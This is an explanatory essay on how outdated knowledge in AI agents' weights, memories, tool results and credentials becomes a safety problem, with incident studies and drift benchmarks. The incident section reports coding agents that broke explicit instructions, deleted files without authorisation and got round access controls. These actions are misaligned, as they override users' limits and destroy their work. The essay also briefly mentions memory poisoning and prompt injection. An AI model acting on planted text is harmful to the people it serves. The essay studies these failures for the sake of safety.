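# Stale knowledge in deployed AI agents as a safety problem

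## What stale knowledge is and where an agent keeps it

Stale knowledge is information that was true or valid when its holder acquired it but no longer is when the holder uses it. It matters for AI agents, which are language models that take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. An agent with stale knowledge may install a version of a software library in which engineers have since found a security hole, or pay an invoice after a manager has withdrawn the approval. Database designers and the engineers who built the web faced the same problem decades ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

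### The agent's loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that runs a loop. The software gives the model a request, together with descriptions of the tools it may use and whatever notes or documents look useful. The model produces either an answer or a call to a tool. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next round. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one round as two equations:

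aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The model π chooses the action aₜ from the new input xₜ, the memories that the reading operation R finds in the store Mₜ, and the current goals gₜ. The operation U then updates the store using the environment's response oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. Only xₜ comes from the present, and even it may be old if a tool returns a stored copy. The memories date from earlier rounds and π from training. An outdated record can also shape an action whose outcome U then adds to the store as experience. Du remarks that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

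### Staleness as an interval

Most facts that an agent acts on hold for a period, the validity interval, which starts at some time a and ends at some time b. Suppose the agent acquires the fact at time s and uses it at time t. The fact is stale at t if

a ≤ s < b ≤ t.

Knowledge is stale if it was true when the agent acquired it but had stopped being true by the time the agent used it. If a fact holds from time a until time b, the interval includes a but not b. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) applies this convention to offices and posts, so the predecessor's name is already wrong on the day a successor takes over. For a fact that still holds, b lies in the future and is usually unknown.

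*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes valid time, when a fact is true in the reality the database models, from transaction time, when the database holds the fact as current and can return it. A record is stale in the interval after its valid time ends and before its transaction time does.

Elbadry and colleagues give examples that distinguish staleness from similar errors, using Llama-2, whose training data ends in September 2022. The model gave a stale answer for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Wolf, who held the office when the data ended, but Shapiro had since succeeded him. For the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, it named Bilić, who isn't in the dataset's list of the club's coaches. This answer was never right, so it is a hallucination, or confabulation. For the owner of the computer maker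 Dynabook in 2020, it named Toshiba, when Sharp already owned the company. That answer had once been right, but the error isn't staleness, because ownership changed before the training data ended and the model could have learned the newer fact.

A reviewer can often catch a hallucinated claim by looking for its source and finding none. The same check can miss a stale claim, because a source exists and supports it.

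Planted falsehoods also need separate treatment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes poisoned memory, which is text that an attacker gets into the store during one ordinary interaction and that takes effect much later. This text was never true, and the attacker wrote it to deceive. Checking who wrote a record helps against poisoning but does little against staleness, because a stale record may have been correct when an honest, competent author wrote it.

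Ignorance of something new is also different from stale knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that its models may not be aware of events after their training data ends. A model with no information about a medicine approved last month has no outdated belief about that medicine. But if doctors now prescribe it instead of an older one, the model's recommendation of the older one is stale, and the new medicine's arrival has caused both ignorance and stale knowledge.

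Age alone settles nothing, as three cases show.

- **An old statute.** A legislature passed it in 1974 and has never amended it. An agent that read it last year and applies it today is using current law. A rule against relying on anything older than five years would throw it out.
- **A one-minute-old price.** An agent reads a share price at 10:00:00, the price moves at 10:00:20, and the agent places its order at 10:01:00. The price is stale after forty seconds of being wrong.
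- **A guideline awaiting repeal.** In March an authority announces that a guideline will lapse on 1 July. An agent that read the guideline in February and follows it in May is acting on a valid rule, even if it has missed the announcement. On 1 July the same stored text becomes stale, although nobody publishes anything that day.

The guideline also shows that, for a delayed action, t is the time to which the action applies. If the agent draws up a plan in May for work in August, the rule has to hold in August. A document's publication date does not reveal b either, and this matters a good deal in medicine and law.

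A value that changes and then changes back is harder to classify. Elbadry and colleagues count a fact as drifted only if the right answer now differs from the right answer at the training cutoff. A price that rises and returns to its old level has not drifted by that test, but the old reading is stale by the interval test. The simpler comparison is usually enough for a price, but not for a permission, because a manager who withdraws consent and later grants it again may have attached new conditions.

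Web caching uses the same words in another sense. A cache is a local store of earlier responses, which software reuses to save time and traffic. *HTTP Caching*, the Internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, calls a stored response "fresh" while its age is below an assigned lifetime and "stale" afterwards. The operator of the original site normally sets that lifetime, expecting that the content will not change meaningfully before it runs out. That expectation can be wrong, so a fresh response may be out of date and a stale one may still be right. Software can compute a response's age by itself, but it has to check with a source to find out whether the content is still valid. The standard requires a cache without a clock to check with the original site before every reuse. A language model has no clock either, unless the surrounding software puts the date and time into its input.

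### The six places

An agent's information sits in six places, which differ in what can change, who finds out, and what reaches the agent.

| Place | What changes | Who knows first | What signal the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anything in the world after the training data ends | The people involved, then the public | None, unless newer text enters the input |
| Retrieved documents | The original text, or the state of affairs it describes | The publisher, or whoever made the change | Sometimes a retrieval date, seldom a notice of replacement |
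| Long-term memory | A user's circumstances, a project's settings | The user or the project's staff | Often only a later remark that implies the change |
| Earlier tool results in the working context | Files, prices and records that others can alter | The system that holds the record | None until the agent calls the tool again |
| Tool definitions | A tool's name, inputs or behaviour | The operator of the tool | A change notice to the surrounding software, or an error when the call fails |
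| Approvals and credentials | A person's consent, role or contract | That person, or the access system | An error if the system refuses the credential, otherwise none |

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold whatever the model can recall without looking anything up. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge is frozen once training ends. The training cutoff is the latest date that the training data represents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the cutoff of a model released on 1 September 2026, so the model was more than two months behind on its first day. Anthropic's current model table, which includes the newer Fable 5.2, also shows June 2026. The gap grows for as long as people use a model.

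A single cutoff date also hides differences between subjects. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular resource actually ends. In its example, a person asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. One cause is that developers train on large web archives whose dates don't match those of the pages inside them. Another is that they remove duplicates imperfectly. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs from a model's answers, likewise finds that they can differ from the cutoff the developer declares. In the interval test, s therefore varies by subject even within one model, and usually nobody outside the developer can look it up.

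The usual remedy for frozen weights is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits a collection of documents into passages beforehand and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes, the software finds the closest passages and places them in the model's input. Tang and colleagues note that in an agent, the model itself chooses whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. It still searches an index that somebody built earlier. The indexed copy can be older than the original document, and the original can itself be out of date, so re-indexing every night addresses only the first delay.

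Ranking records by similarity does not help an agent choose between old and new versions of a fact. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) describes a store that contains "the service runs on port 8000" and, added after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port matches both sentences about equally well. Yadav, who sells a memory product, proposes giving each record a start and an end date, and setting the old record's end date when a contradicting record arrives. This is what database designers call valid time, and it works only if someone enters the new port number in the store.

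An agent that opens a web page directly may also get a stored copy. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* stores pages to reduce repeated requests, and its documentation warns that the content may not be the latest version at the address. Each result includes the time of retrieval, but this doesn't show when the text stopped being correct. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer asked Claude about a limit in the messaging service Slack. Claude kept answering 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the correct page, where the developer saw 201 rows and 20,000 characters. A stored copy was the most likely cause, though the developer did not prove it. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not even include the time when the company stored a page, and that they should not be used to prove a source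 was current.

Companies have a security reason to let agents use old copies of web pages. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex can search either a stored index or the live web. Live pages are newer, but they expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page.

Long-term memory holds what an agent keeps from one session to the next. Du divides it into episodic memory (records of particular events), semantic memory (general facts drawn from them) and procedural memory (reusable skills). In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system condenses this into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The condensed record is more convenient but omits the dates, so finding out how old the evidence is requires going back to the episodes, if the system still has them.

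People rarely announce that an old remark no longer applies. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, use the term implicit conflict for cases where a later observation makes an earlier belief untenable but no one retracts it. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Both remarks concern the user's home, so a careful reader can match them. The conflict is harder to detect when a change in one attribute affects another. A user who cycles to work might report a broken leg and ask how to recover. The message does not mention commuting, but a cycling route would now be bad advice. The old memory may hold again when the leg heals, so deleting it would also be a mistake. Ding and colleagues add that an old memory can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired.

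The working context is the text in front of the model during a task, including the results of earlier tool calls. An agent that lists the files in a folder at step 3 still has the same list at step 40, even if people or other programs have changed the folder since. The list is cached state, even if no one meant to build a cache. Reading the folder again gives the agent a newer list, but the folder can still change during the check-to-use gap, the time between checking something and acting on it.

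Tool definitions describe which tools exist and what inputs they take. Many agents receive them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Under MCP's *Caching* (2026), each list of tools comes with a time-to-live in milliseconds, and the client (the software around the model) may treat the list as fresh until that time has passed. The specification calls this "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", because the operator may change the tools sooner. A change notice makes the stored list stale at once. If the client fails to fetch a new list, it may keep using the expired one. MCP's *TTL for list results*, the proposal behind the time-to-live, argues that notices alone were not enough because, until one arrived, a client could not tell whether a list changed daily or every second.

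All these signals go to the client, which may not pass them on. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, users complain that the editor ignored change notices during a session, so newly added tools never appeared. The same fault would hide the removal of a tool. If an operator changes what a tool does but not its name or description, the list stays the same and there may be no notice at all.

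Approvals and credentials fit the definition although they are neither true nor false. They are valid until they expire or the grantor revokes them. An approval is a person's consent to an action, while a credential is the token or password that a computer system accepts as proof of access, and the two can end at different times. Ding and colleagues point out that a cached credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The system then accepts the call without an error, so the agent cannot tell from the exchange that the user's consent has ended.

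## The argument that acting on stale knowledge is a safety problem

Every organisation has some out-of-date information, and most of it does little harm, so the claim that staleness in AI agents is a safety problem needs an argument. In the version below, a "belief" is any information that an agent's action depends on.

1. Agents produce lasting effects.
2. A stale belief usually raises no error, so an action based on it looks normal.
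3. The harm can be irreversible, or it can fall on people who never chose the risk.
4. Ordinary quality scores do not register that harm.
5. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, and developers have to analyse hazards, safeguards and severity.

"Safety" here means operational safety, the term *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses for the absence of unintended harm during ordinary, well-meant use. Such harm can occur without an attacker.

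### A controller with an outdated model

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Older theories describe an accident as a chain of events, which usually includes a broken part or a human error. In Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a process, receives feedback about it and acts again. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the process within safe limits.

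A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. The model contains the rules that should hold, the current values, and the ways the process can change. According to Leveson, accidents, particularly those that arise from interactions between parts, most often result from a mismatch between this model and the real process. In one case, the software controlling an aircraft had no information that the plane was on the ground and raised the landing gear.

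An agent fits the description well. Its tool calls affect the process, the results are its feedback, and its model is spread across weights, documents, memories and anywhere else it keeps information. Any part of that model can go stale: a rule (the legal limit on a payment), a current value (the contents of a file) or a way of changing the process (what a tool does when called). Leveson also distinguishes models that are wrong from the start from models that become wrong because feedback is missing, inaccurate or late. Hallucinations are an example of the first kind, and stale knowledge is an example of the second.

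*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how a stale belief helped cause the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with liquid ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, so everyone believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests. This time the two did react, and gas built up. The operators took the alarms and pressure swings for normal signs of a start-up, and added heat because the reactor seemed slow. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave hit two people working opposite. The safety devices had worked as designed. Other causes included too few temperature sensors and a protection system that shut the gas in.

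Leveson uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for the underlying pattern, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. For example, engineers kept the inertial reference software from the European rocket Ariane 4 for Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and they lost the new rocket on its first flight.

STAMP explains how a stale agent could cause an accident, but it isn't evidence that stale agents often do. Leveson developed it from work on aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants. In conventional control software, an engineer can often find the process model in a few variables, but nobody can list everything a language model will rely on in its next action. This makes a mismatch between the model's knowledge and the world harder to find in advance.

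### Lasting effects, with or without a reviewer

An agent working from outdated knowledge can delete, buy or publish things before anyone has read its reasoning, whereas a chatbot's outdated answer has no effect until someone acts on it. The best counts of the resulting faults come from coding assistants, whose users report them publicly on GitHub, a software-hosting site.

Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 such reports from the pages of 13 models and tools, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports looked like safety failures, which left 789, and three people read these and confirmed 547. The researchers also screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185. They drew up a list of 33 types of risk from both collections and graded each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm). An incident can appear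 in several rows of the table.

| What happened | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| It destroyed data, code or files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| It got round an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| A system worked worse or stopped | 411 | 75.1% |
| Someone lost data | 170 | 31.1% |
| A security breach followed | 101 | 18.5% |
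| Severity was high or critical | 326 | 59.6% |

Bug fixing and setup or configuration, which change the state of a system, account for more than 65% of the incidents. The damage was high or critical in 65.1% of bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of setup failures. Documentation and optimisation, which the study groups with read-only tasks, accounted for 46 and 18 incidents, and more than half of these were of medium severity or lower. The grouping is loose, since a developer who asks for faster code normally expects the agent to edit it.

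These figures are consistent with premise 1, but they don't measure how much riskier it is to let an agent change things, because the collection contains only failures. Developers may ask for bug fixes far more often than for documentation, and few people report trivial mishaps. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate failure rates per task, although elsewhere in the paper they write that more autonomy makes a breakdown more likely.

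One objection to premise 1 is that in many workplaces the agent only proposes actions, and any lasting effect comes from a person who could have refused. Leveson answered the same argument about decision aids in 2004. Software that advises an operator controls the process indirectly and needs a correct model of that process, so an error in the software can still lead to an accident.

How much a review helps depends on what the reviewer knows. The manager who withdrew an approval yesterday will spot a payment that relies on it, but a reviewer who checks the payment against the same outdated document the agent used will let it through.

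### Why the action looks normal

Software returns an error when a call is malformed or the system refuses it, but not merely because the agent's reason for making the call is outdated. Some stale information does cause an error, as when an agent calls a function that developers have removed, which is why premise 2 includes the word "usually". These cases are generally less dangerous because the action fails.

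Feedback can even seem to confirm a mistake. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to open and received a signal that it had. Leveson explains that the designers had wired the valves to report that power had reached them, not that they had opened. An agent that pays an invoice gets a similar message, which confirms that the money has gone but doesn't show whether anyone still approved the payment.

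In the clearest case of staleness among the 547 incidents, a near miss, a coding agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and did not examine the code in use. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, it concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild functions that already existed. The user's report contains the line "I would have done it confidently."

The published categories do not show how many other incidents belong with it, because staleness is not one of the 33 types of risk. The study attributes 105 incidents to "contextual retrieval failure", in which an agent worked from a stale or incomplete picture of the project, but it does not distinguish files that had changed from files the agent never opened. Another 134 involve misconfigured tools and interfaces. Some of these may come from outdated training knowledge, but in the study's main example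 the agent added a library without checking that it would run on the customer's hosting platform, and nothing suggests that the library had ever run there.

The study found no incidents of agents adding library versions that were deprecated or had known security holes. If premise 2 is true, few such reports are to be expected, because an insecure library normally works and gives the user nothing to report. But there would also be few reports if agents rarely made the mistake, so the lack of reports is not evidence either way. Overall, the study contains one definite case of staleness, and it harmed nobody.

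Some people expect live search to solve the problem, because an agent that looks everything up doesn't need to rely on old knowledge. A little evidence supports this view. Reports of "contextual forgetting", the category that contains the near miss, fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that the reason may be that models can take in more text at once, though they could not confirm it.

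Search should reduce errors about public facts, such as who holds an office, but it helps less with other kinds of stale knowledge. A web search won't reveal that a colleague edited a file a minute ago or that a manager has changed her mind. An agent that doesn't know its information is out of date also has no particular reason to search. Search can also return outdated documents, which sometimes lead the model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right.

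### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Both objections apply to an incident at Amazon, where a human took the action and the tool had drawn on a company document. Amazon said in a public statement that one of several recent outages of its retail website and app involved an engineer who acted on wrong advice that an AI tool had "inferred" from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the outages involved code written by AI. Amazon called the cause of this one "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting an engineering team's user error have a broader impact than it should have.

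The press described a wider problem. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on internal documents, of a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did damage over a wide area, and of "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the reference to these changes disappeared from the document before the meeting for which staff had prepared it. Roytburg also cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

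Amazon replied that the first report was inaccurate and that the newspaper had corrected some of it. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, nevertheless states that the company added reviews by senior engineers.

Four severe incidents hit Amazon's website in one week. The worst kept shoppers from the checkout, their accounts and product prices for six hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty code deployment, and Amazon describes the outages as separate and unrelated. Roytburg's headline attributes the website's crash to advice from an old wiki, but it would be a mistake to blame the wiki for the six-hour outage. Neither Amazon nor these reports give the length or cost of the outage that involved the wiki.

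Whether the cause was "unrelated to AI" depends on where an investigator stops looking for causes. Leveson illustrates this with the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. The pilot meant to fly towards a radio beacon named Rozo and typed R, its letter on the approach chart. The flight computer used R for a different beacon, so the aircraft turned towards mountains. An investigator can blame the pilot, the chart, the computer's display or the airline's training, and each explanation fits the facts. Leveson argues that preventing the next accident requires considering all of them.

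At Amazon, an engineer followed advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated wiki page, and the company's systems let the effects spread. Amazon names that last failure as the cause. It may well be the most useful one to fix, since doing so would also contain mistakes unrelated to stale knowledge. The stale advice was still part of what happened, and Amazon has also updated its internal guidance.

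The incident shows that outdated text used by an AI tool can affect a live public system, even when a trained engineer acts on the tool's advice. But the tool "inferred" the advice, so it may also have misread the page, and a current page might not have prevented the error. Amazon has not published the page, the advice or the engineer's change. The case is also weak evidence about agents that act alone, because a person carried out the action.

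### Who bears the harm

Premise 3 is easy to support because it claims only that the harm *can* be irreversible or fall on outsiders. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of their incidents critical. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. In another, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for a setup that should have cost about $30. Neither agent acted on stale information, as far as the study shows, but an agent with an outdated belief has the same tools and can do the same damage.

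In those cases, the person who lost the work or money had at least chosen to use an agent. Amazon's shoppers had not, and neither has a patient whose hospital uses one. Such people seldom know which assumptions their safety depends on. Leveson gives the example of implanted pacemakers, whose designers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly while a doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, the original safety analysis no longer held, and a child's parents could not have known this from looking at the device.

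All this is equally true of a programming error, so premise 3 is not specific to staleness. Premise 2 is more distinctive. People can often stop a harmful action if it looks odd, but an action based on an outdated belief may look exactly like the action that was correct a month ago.

### What the scores leave out

Developers usually compare agents by the average share of tasks that they complete. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that such an average counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. They tested 15 models with twelve measures of reliability and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For safety they adapt a formula from risk analysis:

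safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

The first factor is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data. The second is the average severity of those violations, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues exclude this score from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise look good on average.

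Even the safety score can obscure whether an agent's violations are rare and severe or more frequent and minor. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and so does an agent with four minor violations in 100 tasks (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). A buyer therefore has to look at frequency and severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues define a measure for each.

Staleness also makes agents harder to evaluate, because scoring them correctly requires knowing what has changed. A test with an outdated answer key rewards outdated answers, and some benchmark scorers credit an agent for completing an action after its permission has ended. The robustness tests of Rabanser and colleagues come closer to testing for staleness, since they rename a tool's inputs or reorder its output. But these changes preserve the meaning, while a new dose limit or a withdrawn approval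 changes what the agent should do.

A data manager might object that companies already measure outdated information. They appoint owners for documents, set review dates and report what share of records is current. On this view, staleness is an ordinary data governance problem, and AI agents need no separate theory.

Much of the remedy is ordinary. Somebody should have corrected Amazon's wiki whether or not an AI tool was reading it. But a freshness report counts records and leaves out how people or agents use them. If 99% of a company's 10,000 wiki pages are current, the hundred old pages might all be canteen menus, or one might be the procedure for restoring the payments database. A company's list of documents is also unlikely to include a model's weights or the file listing an agent read forty steps ago.

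Leveson proposes more selective monitoring, in which engineers list the assumptions that a design's safety depends on and watch those for change. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst would have monitored one such assumption. A company can treat this monitoring as part of data governance, provided that someone starts from the possible harm and works back to the records.

### Telling a safety problem from a quality defect

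The remaining objection concerns premise 5. If every outdated fact is a safety issue, calling something a safety issue no longer helps anyone decide what to deal with first. STAMP does not settle this. Leveson points out that it can analyse almost any loss, including damage to a company's reputation, so a defect is not a safety problem just because STAMP explains it.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, offers a way to decide when stale knowledge is a safety problem. Stakeholders first name the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then map who controls what, look for control actions that could lead to those losses, and work out why a controller might take them. Stale knowledge is one possible reason, so analysts need to consider the age of a piece of information only if an unsafe action depends on it.

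Engineers can apply the method to AI systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses it on a tool in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, a layer of automatic checks and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include a "constitution" that changes between runs and a report that is emailed while errors are unresolved. The analysis adds a constraint on the tool for each hazard. It identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does.

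For stale information, the same reasoning reduces to two questions.

1. If the information is out of date, could the action that depends on it contribute to a serious loss? The people responsible should write the list of such losses beforehand. It would normally include injury, a security breach, an unlawful act, and the loss of data or money that the owner cannot easily replace.
2. If it could, will the people affected notice in time and put things right at little cost?

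Staleness is merely a quality defect if the answer to the first question is no or the answer to the second is yes. Otherwise, it is a safety problem. A safeguard such as a second check lowers the risk but does not change the classification, because it protects only as long as somebody maintains it.

If an agent tells a customer that a bookshop closes at eight when it now closes at six, the customer finds the door locked and comes back the next day. A wasted journey isn't on the list of serious losses, so this is a quality defect, and average accuracy is a good way to measure it. But if the shop is the only pharmacy open that evening and the customer has run out of insulin, the same error could contribute to an injury, and the customer would discover it too late.

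Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a medicine for patients with weak kidneys, and an agent in a hospital still prescribes the old maximum. The patient could be seriously harmed and has no practical way to notice the mistake. This is a safety problem even if the agent gets 999 doses in 1,000 right. The same outdated figure in an essay on the history of the medicine would only be a quality defect, as long as nobody used the essay to prescribe.

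A pharmacist who compares each prescription with a current dose table makes the hospital much safer. But if the pharmacy's software takes its limits from the same outdated table as the agent, the prescription passes both checks and the patient still gets twice the permitted dose.

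## Measuring how outdated a model's training knowledge is

A company that lets an agent act on what its model recalls needs to know how much of that knowledge is outdated. Researchers measure this with temporal-drift benchmarks, sets of questions whose correct answers change over time.

### How a drift benchmark works

People who build tests of outdated knowledge start with facts whose answers change on known dates. Many take these facts from Wikidata, a free public database that records, for example, when each mayor of a city took office and left. They need the training cutoff of every model they test, and they choose a reference date, the day that counts as "now". They then use a rule to compare each model's answers with the dated answers on record.

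Suppose Adams ran a port authority from 2014 until March 2019, Brown ran it until May 2024, and Chen has run it since. A researcher sets the reference date at 1 June 2026 and asks a model whose training data ends in December 2023 who runs the authority now.

| Answer | Position on the timeline | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | In office on the reference date | Current |
| Brown | In office at the cutoff, since replaced | Formerly correct, and stale |
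| Adams | Left before the cutoff | Formerly correct, but already wrong when training ended |
| Diaz | Never held the post | Never correct |

Suppose a newer model, with training data up to December 2025, also answers "Brown". This wrong answer, unlike the older model's, belongs in the same class as "Adams", because Brown had left before the newer model's cutoff. More recent training data could correct the older model, but the newer model already had data from after Brown left.

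A model's declared cutoff may not match what it has learned, and some developers publish no cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 has none. The timeline can also be out of date. An audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that about 75% of its Wikidata questions on company headquarters had stale answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019.

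The rule makes mistakes too. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) compared the labels of an earlier benchmark, DyKnow, with human judgements. People agreed with only 69% of DyKnow's "outdated" labels, and DyKnow caught 78% of the answers they considered outdated. When the researchers also asked models for the date each answer became true, and checked that date, the figures rose to 95% and 88%.

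### When the answer key is out of date

Most benchmarks store one answer per question and never change it. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for correctly answering "India".

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks, looked up current answers on the web in July 2025, and tested eight models on the questions. For question i, let yᵢ be the stored answer, yᵢ* the current answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of time-sensitive questions.

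Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ*] − 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ])

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of stored answers that are out of date. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model's correct answer is marked wrong. The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the stored answers.

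Suppose a benchmark has ten questions and four of its stored answers are outdated, so its drift score is 40%. A model gives the current answer to eight questions, including three of those four, and gives the outdated stored answer to the fourth of them. The misleading rate is 30%, because the benchmark marks three current answers wrong. The model is right on 80% of the questions but scores 60%, a gap of +20 percentage points, and one of its six points is for an outdated answer.

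Jiang and colleagues found drift scores between 24% and 64%. These scores cover only time-sensitive questions, so the last column below multiplies them by the proportion of questions that are time-sensitive.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Dataset Drift Score | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
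| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1% of time-sensitive questions. The largest effect on a total score is about 4.5 points, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models, and it puts the one with newer knowledge at a disadvantage.

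The BoolQ figure is too high to fit the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the stored answer on 73.3%. It must have matched both on at least 51%, and on those questions the stored answer is still current, so the drift score cannot exceed 49%. The misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions is also hard to believe. Taken literally, it means the model knew the current answer to 99% of the questions whose answers had changed and only 17% of those whose answers hadn't. A likely reason is that a language model decided whether two answers stated the same fact, and its decisions may be inconsistent. People also checked a sample of the looked-up answers and found about one in ten wrong. The exact percentages are therefore not credible, though the direction of the finding is.

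BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passage can be outdated as well as the answer key. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini's gap was +4.4 points, so it agreed more with current facts than with the answer key. With the passage, the gap was −14.9 points. Seven of the eight models shifted in the same direction when given the passage, which suggests that old text in the input can override newer knowledge in the weights.

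### Tests that keep up with the world

One response to a benchmark's ageing is to replace its questions. RealTimeQA (Kasai et al., 2023) takes new questions each week from news quizzes by outlets such as CNN. *OKBench* (2025) puts the number at about 30 a week, a small number for comparing models.

FreshQA (Vu et al., 2024) is a set of about 600 questions whose answers people still update. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) used 418 questions from the 21 April 2026 version, of which 147 have answers that never change, 127 have answers that change slowly and 144 have answers that change fast. A model could therefore get 35% of them right without knowing anything that changes. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) add that many of the changing answers change slowly and predictably, so strong models can answer a large share without searching. Their benchmark generates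 new questions from news that appeared after the models' cutoffs. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) also generates questions automatically, using the differences between two snapshots of Wikidata, so it depends on someone having updated Wikidata.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle time more broadly. It fixed the reference date at 31 December 2024 and tested 15 models on five abilities: recalling who held a position at a given time, coping with text from the wrong period, refusing questions about impossible dates, understanding indirect descriptions of time, and reasoning about dates. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 79.4, which includes 99.4 for declining to answer questions about the year 2050. It recalled the right answer only 72% of the time when a question named a single date.

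Average recall varied widely by subject: about 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organisations. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how much dated information the public sources contain about each subject. A model that reliably recalls heads of state may still be unreliable about who chairs a trade body.

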